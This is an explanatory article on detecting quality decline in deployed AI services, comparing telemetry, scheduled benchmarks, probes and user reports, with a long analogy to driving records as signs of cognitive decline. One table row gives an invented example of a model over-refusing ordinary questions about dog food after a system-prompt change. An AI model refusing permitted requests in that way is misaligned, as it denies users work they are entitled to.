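# Detecting decline in deployed AI models: everyday usage data compared with scheduled benchmarks

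## What drift in a deployed model is, and how it can be watched for

Most people use a large AI model through an app or an API (the interface by which other software sends it requests), while the model itself runs on computers that belong to its maker or a hosting company. Whoever runs the service can change it at any time. A change that users do not hear about is called a silent update, and some silent updates make the answers worse. Capability drift is a change over time in how well such a service does the same work, though in practice people nearly always worry about decline.

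Suppose a model gets slightly worse on a Tuesday, so that one in fifty of the answers it would have gotten right on Monday is now wrong. A benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers) run that night might show a slightly lower score, or it might not, because scores vary from run to run anyway. By then thousands of people will have used the model, and some will have asked for the same answer twice or deleted code they would normally have kept. This behavior might give an earlier warning than the benchmark, but it might also have other causes.

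### What can change when the weights do not

A trained language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that do not degrade over time. The same file, run a year later with the same software, settings and chips, computes the same thing. Its skill at a task such as long division therefore stays the same, although its information about the world goes out of date.

The output does vary slightly. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply (a token is a word or a piece of one). The probabilities fluctuated around an average. A server handles many people's requests in one batch, and the other requests slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different chips. This variation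 is not drift as long as the average stays the same.

Users interact with a deployed system, which includes the weights, serving software, default settings, system prompt and surrounding tools. Any of these can lower quality by itself. The examples in this table are invented.

| Layer | What it is | A bad Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produced | A newer version writes better prose and makes more slips in tax sums |
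| Number precision | How many bits store each weight | Engineers go from 16 bits to 4 to save memory, and long proofs start to go astray |
| Hardware and serving software | The chips, and the program that runs the model on them | New chips add numbers in a different order, and a close call between two words goes the other way |
| Routing | The rule that assigns each request to a server or a model | In the evening rush, overflow goes to a smaller model |
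| System prompt | Standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation | A new line forbids medical advice, and the model begins to refuse questions about dog food |
| Reasoning effort | How much working the model writes out before it answers | A travel assistant gets a smaller allowance and stops checking that connections leave enough time |
| Agent software | The program that gives the model files, tools and a memory of the task | A search tool now returns only ten matches, and the bug is in the eleventh |

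Researchers can measure the lower layers one at a time, because anyone may download an open model and run it in different ways. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models on four benchmarks, keeping weights, precision and hardware fixed and changing only the inference engine, the program that runs the model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, one small reasoning model scored 78.5 percent under the reference software and 61.9 percent under an engine named Ollama. This 16.6-point gap was the largest. In half of the twenty pairings of model and benchmark, all the scores were within 3.2 points of one another, and both gaps above ten points came from Ollama. Some of the variation came from default settings that a user could correct. The rest came from tiny numerical differences, which can change one token early in an answer and thereby alter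 the text that follows.

The effect of storing a model at lower precision seems to depend on the test. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) reports that 8-bit storage lowers scores by less than 0.8 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and that 4-bit storage lowers them by up to about 4 points on GSM8K, a mathematics test. In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) compared nineteen live services that offer the same open model. The six with 8-bit or "turbo" versions scored on average 5.5 points lower on a harder mathematics test than those at 16 bits. Gao and colleagues also report that MMLU-style questions can show no gap at all, which is consistent with the small loss on MMLU in the first paper. Commercial services differ in more than precision, however, so precision may not account for all of the 5.5 points. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) suggests that low-bit models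 show this pattern because small errors can compound over the many steps of a long problem, while scores on general tests barely move. A nightly benchmark of short general questions could therefore stay level through a change that people using the model for mathematics would soon notice.

A measurement covers only the layers between the model and the point where the question enters. Benchmarks that send questions through the API, as many do, miss changes in the agent software built on top of it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, all in layers above the API, which worked as before.

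A customer also cannot easily tell which part of a deployed system has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) takes the perspective of businesses that build on somebody else's model. In its trials, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the model's answer to the same prompt the next day failed a test for safe encoding. Chishti and colleagues suspected an unannounced change in the infrastructure. With only three to five runs per prompt, chance could have produced the same result, and they list ordinary randomness alongside new weights, new safety policies and new serving software as causes that a customer cannot separate.

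### A worse system, harder work or pickier users

When a measure from real use falls, the system may have got worse, or people may be asking it to do different work. For example, if a coding assistant completes 90 percent of easy tasks and 50 percent of hard ones, its overall success rate drops from 82 to 74 percent when hard tasks grow from a fifth of its traffic to two fifths, even though the assistant has not changed. The usage mix, meaning the shares of different users and tasks in the traffic, shifts all the time as terms start, large customers sign up, and people learn what the tool is good for and bring it harder problems.

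Users' standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and choose a winner, a tie or "both are bad". They kept only pairs of models whose versions do not change. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against a mean of 17.1 percent. Through 2024, when most votes were cast, the stronger model kept the same share of the votes that picked a winner. Individual voters also chose "both are bad" more often over time, so newcomers with higher standards cannot fully explain the rise.

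One weakness is that a fixed version can still run with different settings. To check for this, Chen and colleagues looked separately at models whose answers had stayed steady in length. The rise for those models was 1.16 points a month, about a third smaller but still clear. That check would miss a change in serving that lowered quality without affecting length. Even so, a provider that took its satisfaction ratings at face value over those months could easily have concluded that an unchanged model had declined.

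A fixed test with an answer key keeps the tasks and the grading the same, so a lower score suggests that the system got worse. In ordinary use, both the requests and the way answers are judged can change, so anyone relying on usage records has to separate these changes from a decline in the system by other means, such as comparing results across similar requests.

### Four ways of watching

Internet engineers distinguish between active and passive measurement. Morton (2016), in *Active and Passive Metrics and Methods (with Hybrid Types In-Between)*, calls a method active if it generates traffic in order to measure, and passive if it only observes traffic that would be there anyway.

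Passive telemetry is what an AI service records during ordinary use, without setting a test or asking anyone to report, such as how long the answers are, how often users repeat a request, and whether they keep the code. A scheduled evaluation runs a fixed set of test tasks at set times, such as before a release or once a day. An active probe is a small artificial request sent often to a live service to check whether its output has changed. By Morton's definition, evaluations and probes are both active. User reports, such as complaints or ratings, are hard to classify as passive or active because they arise from ordinary use but exist only if users choose to send them.

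| | Provider | Business building on the model | Outsider | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive telemetry | All of its traffic | The traffic of its own product | Nothing, unless someone publishes data | Mostly a proxy; a right-or-wrong answer where the work carries its own check, as when code passes or fails its tests |
| Scheduled evaluation | Yes, even before release | Yes, with tasks of its own | Yes, through the public service | A right-or-wrong answer, on the test tasks only |
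| Active probe | Yes | Yes | Yes | A proxy: same or different |
| User report | Ratings and support requests | Its customers' complaints | Public forums | A proxy: somebody's opinion |

The last column explains much of the appeal of scheduled evaluations. In live use, usually nobody knows the right answer. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology publication that draws on workshops with practitioners, lists the lack of reliable correct answers among the main barriers to monitoring AI systems after release. Such answers arrive late, are expensive to obtain or never arrive. The publication also names telemetry as an underused resource. Scheduled evaluations, however, cover only the tasks their designers included and produce no data between runs.

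Probes can check a model between benchmark runs at little cost. Chauvin and colleagues sent probes every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each a particular offering of a model by one provider. Gao and colleagues run a short probe every five minutes, a small set of benchmarks every day and the full set every week.

A probe cannot show whether a change did harm. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that replacing a single component inside one engine altered the generated text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts, but the new text may be just as good. *RADE* (2026) makes the same point about a simple drift measure, the share of requests on which two successive versions of a system choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering or declining. A value above zero does not necessarily indicate a failure, because the update may have been an improvement, but the measure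 identifies which requests someone should inspect.

User reports, by contrast, are about harm from the start and can pick up faults that nobody thought to test for. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that the perception that performance had declined rose by 6.8 percentage points around a fault in Claude Opus 4.1 that Anthropic acknowledged. But the people who speak up may not represent all users. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or only the unhappy ones to respond. Rising standards of the kind seen on Chatbot Arena would also produce complaints even without a fault.

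### Measuring the monitors themselves

These methods can be compared using a few measures of how good a monitor is. One is AUC, short for "area under the curve", which is the chance that a monitor scores a random affected case higher than a random unaffected one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, a monitor might track the share of requests that users repeat each day. If that share is higher on a random day from a period of decline than on a random healthy day 80% of the time, the AUC is 0.8. AUC measures how well the monitor separates the two kinds of day, but it doesn't determine what share should trigger an alarm.

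That choice fixes the false alarm rate, which is how often a monitor signals a decline when there is none. A monitor that goes off on one healthy day in a hundred gives three or four false alarms a year, which most teams could tolerate. An hourly check with the same 1 percent rate on 189 endpoints, however, produces about 45 false alarms a day. Chauvin and colleagues therefore flagged a change only when their statistic rose at least twelve standard deviations above its recent average. A stricter threshold also misses more real changes, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) counts these misses alongside false alarms when measuring a detector's accuracy.

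Detection delay is the time between the start of a decline and the alarm. If quality falls on Tuesday morning and the alarm comes on Friday morning, the delay is three days. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts failures by this delay into immediate ones, which set off an alert within minutes, delayed ones, which take hours or days to detect, and silent ones, which surface weeks or months later through an audit or a complaint. Server overloads are usually immediate failures because the servers return errors. A model that has drifted returns fluent text and no error code, so the counts on an ordinary dashboard stay level.

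Testing any of these measures requires knowing when the system was actually worse. That takes a reference standard, an independent judgement of the true state, such as a biopsy used to check a blood test. For a monitor of AI services, it might be the provider's own log of what it changed and when, but outsiders rarely see such a log. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes in their hourly data. When they had asked four providers about earlier suspicions, two did not reply and two declined to give details. Nobody outside those companies can say how many of the 37 were real, let alone how many made the answers worse. In the laboratory, researchers can get round this with a planted change, which is a deliberate change of known size, to see whether a monitor detects it, though planted changes may not resemble accidental ones.

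Doctors looking for early cognitive decline in older people have a similar difficulty. Clinic tests may be a year or more apart, and a person can do well on them for an hour while everyday life is already getting harder. Researchers on ageing began to look for earlier signs in driving, because it is a demanding task that many older people do most days and a small recorder in the car can log it without a test.

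## Driving records as a sign of cognitive decline

Most of the driving studies are about detecting mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a measurable loss of thinking skills that is not yet dementia. Most people with MCI still live independently, and many still drive.

### What the logger records

Much of the research comes from the DRIVES project (Driving Real-World In-Vehicle Evaluation System) at Washington University in St. Louis. A commercial GPS logger plugs into the diagnostic port of each volunteer's own car and records the date, time, position and speed every 30 seconds during a drive (Bayat, Babulal and colleagues, 2021, *GPS driving*). Volunteers drive where they like and do nothing else for the study. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels a quarter of a mile between records, so finding its exact route requires fitting the points to a street map.

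Researchers summarize each driver's records in about two dozen numbers, often month by month. The table lists some common ones, mostly as Bayat and colleagues define them.

| Feature | How researchers compute it | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Trip counts | Trips in a month, sorted by length (for instance 5 to 10 miles) or by time of day | Fewer errands, or no more night driving |
| Radius of gyration | The typical distance between a person's destinations and the center of them all, with frequent destinations counting more | Life is shrinking towards home |
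| Entropy | How hard it is to predict where the next trip will end | The same few places, over and over |
| Speeding | Trips at 6 miles an hour or more above the limit | Inattention if it rises, caution if it falls |
| Hard braking | Moments when the car loses more than 8 miles an hour in one second, per mile driven | Late reactions if it rises, slow and careful driving if it falls |
| Jerk | How abruptly the car's acceleration changes | A less steady foot on the pedals |

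In its standard form, entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all destinations, where p is the share of trips that end at each one. A driver who divides their trips equally among four places scores 2 bits. If the same driver begins to make 85 percent of their trips to one of those places, a supermarket, and 5 percent to each of the other three, the score drops to about 0.85 bits, although the number of places is the same.

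The reference standard in DRIVES is a yearly examination that combines memory and reasoning tests with the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR). For the CDR, a clinician interviews the volunteer and somebody who knows them well, then rates areas such as memory, judgement and life at home. A score of 0 is normal, 0.5 indicates very mild impairment and 3 is severe dementia. According to WashU's *Subtle cognitive decline precedes end to driving for older adults* (2024), the scale is meant to catch impairments serious enough to affect daily life, and a person's skills can deteriorate for years before the score changes. Driving data might reveal decline during those years, but this is hard to confirm because most driving studies check their results against the same examination, which registers decline late.

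### The DRIVES result

In November 2025 Ling Chen, Ganesh Babulal and colleagues published the project's main result on MCI in the journal *Neurology*. They had up to 40 months of driving data from 298 people with an average age of 75, of whom 56 had MCI and 242 had normal cognition. According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *The Way You Drive Might Signal Mild Cognitive Impairment*, the two groups drove similarly at the start. Four features together (medium-length trips, speeding, entropy and maximum distance) distinguished the groups with an AUC of 0.82 (95 percent confidence interval 0.75 to 0.89), where 0.5 is chance.

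When the team added demographic facts, cognitive test scores and APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, the AUC rose to 0.87. Working out what driving contributes also requires the figure for a model that uses those added facts without driving data, and published accounts differ on it. Awesome Capital's *Driving Patterns May Signal Early Cognitive Trouble* (2025), a blog's copy of a report by the medical news site MedPage Today, gives an AUC of 0.73, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.80. The press release gives "76% accuracy", and the abstract gives no figure. The 0.73 is the better one to use because it has an interval and is an AUC, like the figures for the other two models.

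None of these numbers measures accuracy, which is the share of people a model puts in the right group. Practical Neurology's *Driving Patterns May Reveal Early Cognitive Decline* (2025) reports "87% accuracy" in its opening paragraph and an AUC of 0.87 a few lines later, as if they were separate findings. Because 242 of the 298 drivers were normal, a model that called everybody normal would be 81 percent accurate but have an AUC of 0.5.

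The model using only driving data had a higher AUC than the conventional model, though their intervals overlap. The conventional model's poor performance is odd, because it included cognitive test scores, and cognitive tests helped determine who had MCI. Perhaps the scores dated from the start of the study, before some of the drivers had declined, but the abstract does not include the test dates.

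The figures for change over time, which is what matters for early warning, are more puzzling. According to the abstract, drivers with MCI cut back faster than the others, but the slopes reported beside that claim show slightly faster declines in the normal drivers: −0.501 with MCI and −0.523 without for monthly trips, −0.334 and −0.339 for night trips, and −0.008 and −0.014 for entropy. HealthDay (2025) repeated these pairs while also claiming that the reductions were greater with MCI. The abstract could still be right if the MCI figures are the extra decline beyond the normal group's. But the interval for night trips runs from −0.675 to 0.001, which is hard to reconcile with the reported p-value below 0.001.

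If the groups had begun alike and changed at the same rate, driving could hardly have told them apart, so the printed slopes probably don't mean what they appear to mean. *Early Detours*, a conference abstract from the same project (Chen, Carr and colleagues, 2025), again describes steeper declines with MCI in trips, distance and variety of destinations. It covers 321 drivers, also with 56 cases, and reports AUCs of 0.82 for driving and 0.86 for everything combined. Until someone explains the slopes, it is safer to cite the DRIVES result as evidence that driving distinguishes two groups of people than as evidence that it tracks decline within one person.

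The sample was mostly white and highly educated, and the team had not tried the model on drivers from anywhere else.

### When a model has already met the driver

A far larger project, LongROAD (Longitudinal Research on Aging Drivers), recruited at five sites across the United States. In *Using Naturalistic Driving Data to Predict Mild Cognitive Impairment and Dementia*, Di, Shi and colleagues (2021) analyzed up to 45 months of driving data from 2,977 LongROAD volunteers, who were aged 65 to 79 and had no significant cognitive impairment when they joined. By April 2019, 33 of them had a new diagnosis of MCI and 31 of dementia. These diagnoses came from medical records and annual interviews rather than a yearly battery of tests.

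Di and colleagues computed 29 driving variables for each month and trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to tell impaired months from healthy ones. The AUC was 0.76 for driving alone, 0.64 for demographics (age, sex, ethnicity and education) and 0.90 for both together. The researchers put more weight on the F1 score, a kind of average of the share of alarms that are right and the share of cases that the model catches. The F1 score was 0.66 for driving, 0.29 for demographics and 0.88 for both. Columbia Engineering's *Driving Behaviors Harbor Early Signals of Dementia* announced "highly accurate algorithms".

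The test was much easier than real use would be. Di and colleagues treated every month as a separate data point and picked the test months at random. Each driver had contributed about thirty months on average, so the random forest had usually trained on other months from the people it was tested on. Driving habits are fairly distinctive, such as going to the same supermarket or visiting the grandchildren every Thursday. A forest can learn to identify drivers and match them to their diagnoses without learning anything that would help with a stranger, a problem statisticians call leakage. Age, sex, ethnicity and education would make drivers even easier to identify, which may be why the model that combined them with driving data did so much better than the models that used only one or the other.

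The test set also had an unrealistically high share of impaired months, 102 of 179 (57 percent), compared with 1.2 percent in the full data. The combined model caught 92 of the 102 impaired months and wrongly flagged 15 of the 77 healthy ones. With the same error rates and the real share of impaired months, only about one in twenty flagged months would be impaired. Di and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to data with so few impaired months.

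Leakage can greatly inflate a model's measured performance. *Human-Centered Multi-Sensor Framework for Identifying Driving Patterns Associated with Cognitive Decline* (Moshfeghi, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,145 recorded trips by 51 drivers in South Florida, ten of whom had MCI. The original analysis treated trips as independent and reported an AUC of 0.972. When the researchers repeated it, testing the model only on drivers whose trips were not in its training data, the AUC fell to 0.698.

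Even that figure overstates how well the driving data works. Nine of the ten people with MCI were women, compared with about a third of the others, and the model's predictions largely reflected this difference. The sensor data alone scored 0.595, with chance performance well inside the interval of 0.404 to 0.773, while a model with demographic facts and no driving data scored 0.722. The number and timing of trips, which seem so informative in St. Louis, did worse than chance in Florida (0.407). The limited signal in the driving data came from braking, turning and speed.

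Tappen, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor-Detected Differences in Behaviors of Older Drivers*, studied 36 drivers with the same kind of sensor at the same university. Three had MCI and ten had "pre-MCI", meaning either the clinical interview or a cognitive test was abnormal, but not both. The team analyzed 4,739 trips from three months of driving and tuned the model on groups of drivers held out of its training. The AUC was 0.886 when each trip was scored separately and 0.72 when each driver's scores were averaged. Tappen and colleagues treat the lower figure as the fair summary. Their interval for it, 0.68 to 0.76, looks too narrow for 36 people; a standard formula gives roughly 0.54 to 0.90. No single driving measure was statistically significant in the final model.

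The studies above all condense each trip or month into averages and counts. *Leveraging Naturalistic Driving Digital Biomarkers for Early Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection* (Al-Hindawi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the raw signals, with speed recorded once a second and the car's movements 24 times a second. Of the 22 people recruited, 19 finished, seven of them with MCI, and most drove for about a week. On drivers absent from its training data, the best neural network classified 78 percent of trips correctly, with an AUC of 0.77. A random forest given only each trip's averages and variability had an AUC of 0.52, close to chance.

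The 0.77 is weak evidence that the fine detail of how someone drives carries a signal that averages hide. The team scored 21 designs on the same 19 people, with no separate test set, and 0.77 was the best result, so some design was bound to look good. The trips were also very unevenly spread, with one healthy driver supplying 126, more than a quarter of the total, and two of the drivers with MCI supplying only three and four. Al-Hindawi and colleagues argue that MCI comes and goes from day to day, and they propose replacing a single verdict with a running score, the share of a person's trips that look impaired. That seems sensible, though such a score means very little for a driver with only three trips.

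| Study | Drivers (impaired) | Driving recorded | AUC from driving alone | Did the model meet the test drivers in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVES, in *Neurology* | 298 (56) | Up to 40 months | 0.82 | No test on outside drivers |
| Di and colleagues | 2,977 (64) | Up to 45 months | 0.76 | Yes, in other months |
| Moshfeghi and colleagues | 51 (10) | 28 months | 0.60 | No |
| Tappen and colleagues | 36 (13) | 3 months | 0.72 | No, in tuning |
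| Al-Hindawi and colleagues | 19 (7) | Mostly a week | 0.77 | No, but the best of 21 designs |

The three studies that tested on drivers not used in training report results from 0.60 to 0.77 and include at most 30 impaired drivers combined. The signal is probably real, since several groups found one using different equipment, but it looks modest, and the groups disagree on which features indicate decline.

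### Whether driving changes before the test result

None of these comparisons can show that driving gives the earlier warning. They use the examination to define who is impaired, so driving can at best agree with it. Suppose a logger flags a woman in March, her examination that June is normal, and her examination the following June is abnormal. The flag came more than a year before the abnormal result, but a study that compared each person's driving with their latest examination would have counted it as a false alarm after the first June.

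To establish whether driving changes precede diagnosis, researchers would need to follow people who start out normal, fix the alarm threshold beforehand, and count the months between alarm and diagnosis. The *Neurology* abstract reports no such interval, although the Neuroscience News summary describes signs "years before clinical diagnosis". Few drivers become impaired while a study is recording them. A two-year DRIVES study, *Impact of cognitive impairment on driving behaviour and route choices*, had 16 newly impaired drivers among its 246. LongROAD had 64, but its labels describe a driver's state in a given month, so the random forest was trained to recognize months of impairment rather than the months leading up to them.

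The closest evidence comes from people who pass the examination but have biological signs of Alzheimer's disease, a stage researchers call preclinical. A protein called amyloid begins to build up in the brain as much as 20 years before dementia, and doctors can detect it with a brain scan or in spinal fluid. Everyone in such a study has a CDR of zero, and the reference standard is a laboratory result that does not depend on behavior. If driving records can distinguish people with amyloid from people without it, they show a difference that the CDR missed.

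Bayat and colleagues used data from all of 2019, to even out the seasons, and compared 64 drivers with preclinical disease to 75 without. Driving data alone gave an AUC of 0.82. Adding age raised it to 0.94, and the APOE variant to 0.96. Unfortunately, the team treated each month of a driver's data as an independent record, then trained on 70 percent of the data and tested on the rest, so most drivers will have been in both the training and test sets.

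The paper's figures suggest that this mattered. A model given only age and APOE status reached 0.88. Yet carriers of the variant were about equally common in the two groups (33 and 30 percent), and the group with preclinical disease was only 3.4 years older on average. If ages follow a bell curve, that gap gives an AUC of about 0.69. The rest probably came from the model recognizing individual drivers, because a person's genes are the same every month and their age is nearly the same. There is a similar doubt about the driving features. The largest difference between the groups, in jerk, was 0.39 standard deviations, which would give an AUC of about 0.61 by itself. A dozen weak features can add up to a strong model, but these have not yet passed a test on new drivers.

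An earlier analysis from the same university, *Naturalistic Driving Behavior as a Neurobehavioral Marker of Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease* (Babulal, 2019), gives lower numbers that are easier to believe. It used a simple regression on five monthly averages: trips per day, trip length, trip time, speeding and hard braking. The sample included 36 drivers with preclinical disease and 134 without. The AUC was 0.73 when the disease was defined by brain scans and 0.68 when it was defined by spinal fluid. Adding demographics and the APOE variant raised these to 0.84 and 0.87. The variables in the regression were selected using the data itself, which tends to inflate results a little, and the abstract mentions no separate test set.

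Long, Babulal and Bayat (2025), in *Characterizing Navigational Changes in Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease*, asked a narrower question, whether people with preclinical disease choose simpler routes. They scored the complexity of each trip as

c = log[(0.66 L + 0.34 R + 1) × D/S]

where L and R are the numbers of left and right turns, D is the distance driven and S is the straight-line distance from start to finish. Left turns weigh more because American drivers have to cross oncoming traffic to make them. A 12-mile drive between points 8 miles apart, with three turns each way, comes to log 6. An almost direct drive with a single right turn comes to about log 1.5.

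Among 111 drivers, 37 percent of whom had preclinical disease, average route complexity did not differ between those with and without the disease. Within the preclinical group, however, older drivers took less complex routes on average than younger ones, a pattern absent in the other group. Long and colleagues suggest that people with early disease gradually switch to easier routes to compensate. But the study compared people of different ages within one year rather than following them as they aged, and age and disease together accounted for only 8 percent of the variation in complexity. The researchers also could not tell who was following a navigation app. Their data came from the same project and year as those of Bayat and colleagues, so the two papers probably share many drivers and do not count as independent confirmation.

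Amyloid is also an imperfect proxy for cognitive decline, because many people who have it never become impaired. *Study protocol for "In-vehicle sensors to detect changes in cognition of older drivers"* mentions that researchers have found the brain changes of Alzheimer's disease in older drivers who died in crashes and had shown no apparent signs of the disease. A driving model that identified amyloid perfectly would therefore flag many people who would never decline and miss people whose thinking was failing for other reasons, such as small strokes.

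The test that driving is compared with also matters, and the CDR is a coarse one. WashU reports that subtle decline on cognitive tests comes before people give up driving. But giving up driving is a late and drastic step, so smaller changes in someone's trips could still appear before their test scores decline. A fair comparison would measure driving and the most sensitive tests available at the same intervals, which these studies do not do.

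### Why people change how they drive

A driver's record can change because the driver has become less able, or has chosen to drive less or avoid some situations. Tappen and colleagues review earlier surveys in which drivers with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) often said they avoided night driving and turns across traffic. They also describe a group of 144 drivers with MCI, 27 percent of whom stopped driving within three years. The evidence on how often people with MCI drive is less clear. *Mild Cognitive Impairment Identification in Geriatric and Primary Care Clinics* cites a survey in which adults with MCI avoided some complex situations but showed no clear difference in how often they drove.

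Drivers may not always know that they are avoiding left turns. Hardt, Basulto-Elias and colleagues (2026), in *Turns and downturns in aging drivers*, note that this avoidance shows up in sensor data although drivers rarely report it. This favors passive recording, since a questionnaire would miss the change.

Self-restriction can also make a failing driver look like a good one. In the Florida data of Moshfeghi and colleagues, drivers with MCI braked hard less often than the others, 0.84 times per trip against 1.22. Tappen and colleagues likewise found more hard braking, more hard turns and higher speeds among the unimpaired, and in the DRIVES conference abstract the drivers with MCI had fewer speeding events. Someone who creeps along familiar streets at noon has little occasion to brake. A monitor that looked only for worse driving would have got these people backwards. (A language model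 does not choose its own work in this way, so its logs need a different reading.)

For screening, it matters little whether a change in driving is deliberate, as long as it accompanies impairment. But healthy people change their driving too. They stop commuting when they retire, and may stop driving at night when they develop cataracts. A woman whose husband has died may make half as many trips, or twice as many if he used to do the driving. Several of these changes lower trip counts, distance and entropy together, just as MCI is supposed to. Tappen and colleagues list weather, physical health, eyesight, hearing, medication and the type of car among the factors that larger studies should account for. Bayat and colleagues add that their logger could not identify the driver, so their data include a few trips made by spouses and friends.

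Comparing each person's driving with their own past driving would remove some of this variation, such as the difference between a city driver and a country one. It would not account for changes caused by a hip replacement or a new job, so somebody has to ask about those.

### What an alarm would be worth

Suppose that one in ten older drivers has mild cognitive impairment (MCI), and that a monitor flags 75 percent of them and 25 percent of the others. These rates are assumptions, but an AUC of 0.82 allows roughly this level of accuracy. Of 1,000 drivers, the monitor would flag 75 of the 100 with MCI and 225 of the 900 without it, so one in four of the 300 flagged drivers would have MCI.

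The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common the condition is. According to the study protocol for in-vehicle sensors, 15 to 20 percent of Americans aged 65 and over have MCI. At 20 percent, 150 of the same monitor's 350 alarms would be correct, or 43 percent. The corrected Florida model did somewhat worse in a sample where a fifth of the drivers had MCI. It flagged eight of the ten drivers with MCI but also 14 of the 41 healthy drivers, so 36 percent of its alarms were correct.

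A stricter threshold would raise fewer false alarms but miss more cases. At 10 percent prevalence, with 75 cases still caught, false alarms would have to fall from 225 to 75 for half of all alarms to be correct. The monitor would then be clearing about 92 percent of healthy drivers. A second model from Moshfeghi and colleagues cleared 95 percent of healthy drivers but caught three of the ten cases.

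A one-in-four hit rate may be acceptable if an alarm leads only to an earlier memory test, but it would be a poor basis for taking away a license. People who stop driving are more likely to become depressed and isolated, according to WashU, and three out of four flagged drivers would face that risk without having MCI. The absence of an alarm is also informative. Of the 700 drivers who are not flagged, 25 (3.6 percent) have MCI, compared with 10 percent of all drivers monitored.

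This research offers very little evidence on how soon an alarm would come. Moshfeghi and colleagues found that their model did best with each person's first 50 trips, or about four months of driving. Someone whose decline begins at a random point in the year waits six months on average for the next annual examination, and possibly much longer if that examination misses it. But four months is the time the model took to classify a driver it had no earlier records for, in a sample with ten cases. Detecting a change in a driver already being monitored is a different task, and the time it takes depends on how large the change is and how much that person's driving normally varies from week to week.

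## How quickly each method can detect a decline

The time it takes to detect a decline in an AI service depends on how large the decline is, how much the measurement varies when nothing is wrong, how often someone checks it, and how much of the measured work the decline affects. Engineers can estimate all four before they build a monitor.

### The wait for the next test

A decline that begins at a random moment between two scheduled tests waits half an interval, on average, for the next one. That test may miss it, and each miss adds a full interval. Let T be the interval between tests and p the chance that any one test catches the decline. The first catch takes 1/p tests on average, of which (1 − p)/p are misses, so

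expected delay = T/2 + T(1 − p)/p

A hypothetical monthly test with a 50% chance of detecting a decline on each run takes 45 days on average to detect one, with 15 days until the first run and 30 more for repeat runs after misses. Raising the chance to 90% cuts the average to about 18 days. A nightly test with a 5% chance takes 19.5 days, so a sensitive monthly test can detect a decline sooner than a weak nightly one. An hourly probe with a 90% chance takes 37 minutes, but it shows only that the output changed.

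The formula assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that a decline missed in March has the same chance of being caught in April. A fixed set of tasks often breaks this assumption. If the test covers the work affected by only half of all declines, p is still 0.5 on average, but the test detects those declines after 15 days and never detects the others, however often it runs.

### How much a score moves by chance

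The chance of detecting a decline depends mainly on noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model passes a share r of n independent questions, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is √(r(1 − r)/n).

A hypothetical daily test, similar in scale to the public tracker MarginLab, runs 50 independent coding tasks with a pass rate of 58 percent. The standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42/50), or about 7 points. On most days, a system that hasn't declined will score between 44 and 72 percent, so one day's result isn't enough to detect a 4-point fall.

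Thirty days of such tests give 1,500 runs. The difference between two months then has a standard error of √(2 × 0.58 × 0.42/1,500), or 1.8 points, and a measured fall of 4 points is 2.2 standard errors, just past the usual cutoff of 1.96. This is still a shaky way to find a decline of that size, because chance would push the measured fall below the cutoff about 40 percent of the time. To plan a more dependable test, a team can use a sample-size formula, which Miller gives in a more general form:

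n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

Here n is the number of runs in each period, δ is the decline to be detected, and V is the variance of the difference between one run from each period. For independent runs, V is the sum of r(1 − r) over the two periods. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real decline, known as the power, at 80 percent. Detecting a fall from 58 to 54 percent takes about 2,400 runs in each period. Detecting half that decline takes four times as many.

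*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of noise. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since a different set might have been easier. Prediction noise comes from the model, which can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A tracker usually runs the same 50 tasks every day, so data noise does not affect comparisons between days.

Suppose, to continue the invented example, that the model always passes 20 of the 50 tasks, never passes 12, and has an even chance on the other 18. The average is still 58 percent, but only those 18 tasks vary, so the daily score has a standard deviation of 4.2 points instead of 7. The difference between two months has a standard error of 1.1 points, so a 4-point fall now stands out clearly. However, the result applies only to these 50 tasks. A different 50 might show no fall, and rerunning the original tasks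 would not reveal that.

Comparing results task by task, known as paired comparison, takes advantage of the same effect. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of McNemar's test (1947), which ignores every task that both versions of a model pass or both fail. In a set of 1,000 tasks, for example, 40 might go from pass to fail and 20 from fail to pass. If the model had not declined, each of these 60 flips would be equally likely to go either way, and 40 or more bad flips would turn up less than 1 percent of the time. The overall scores alone would show a 2-point drop with a standard error of about 2.2 points, which could easily be chance.

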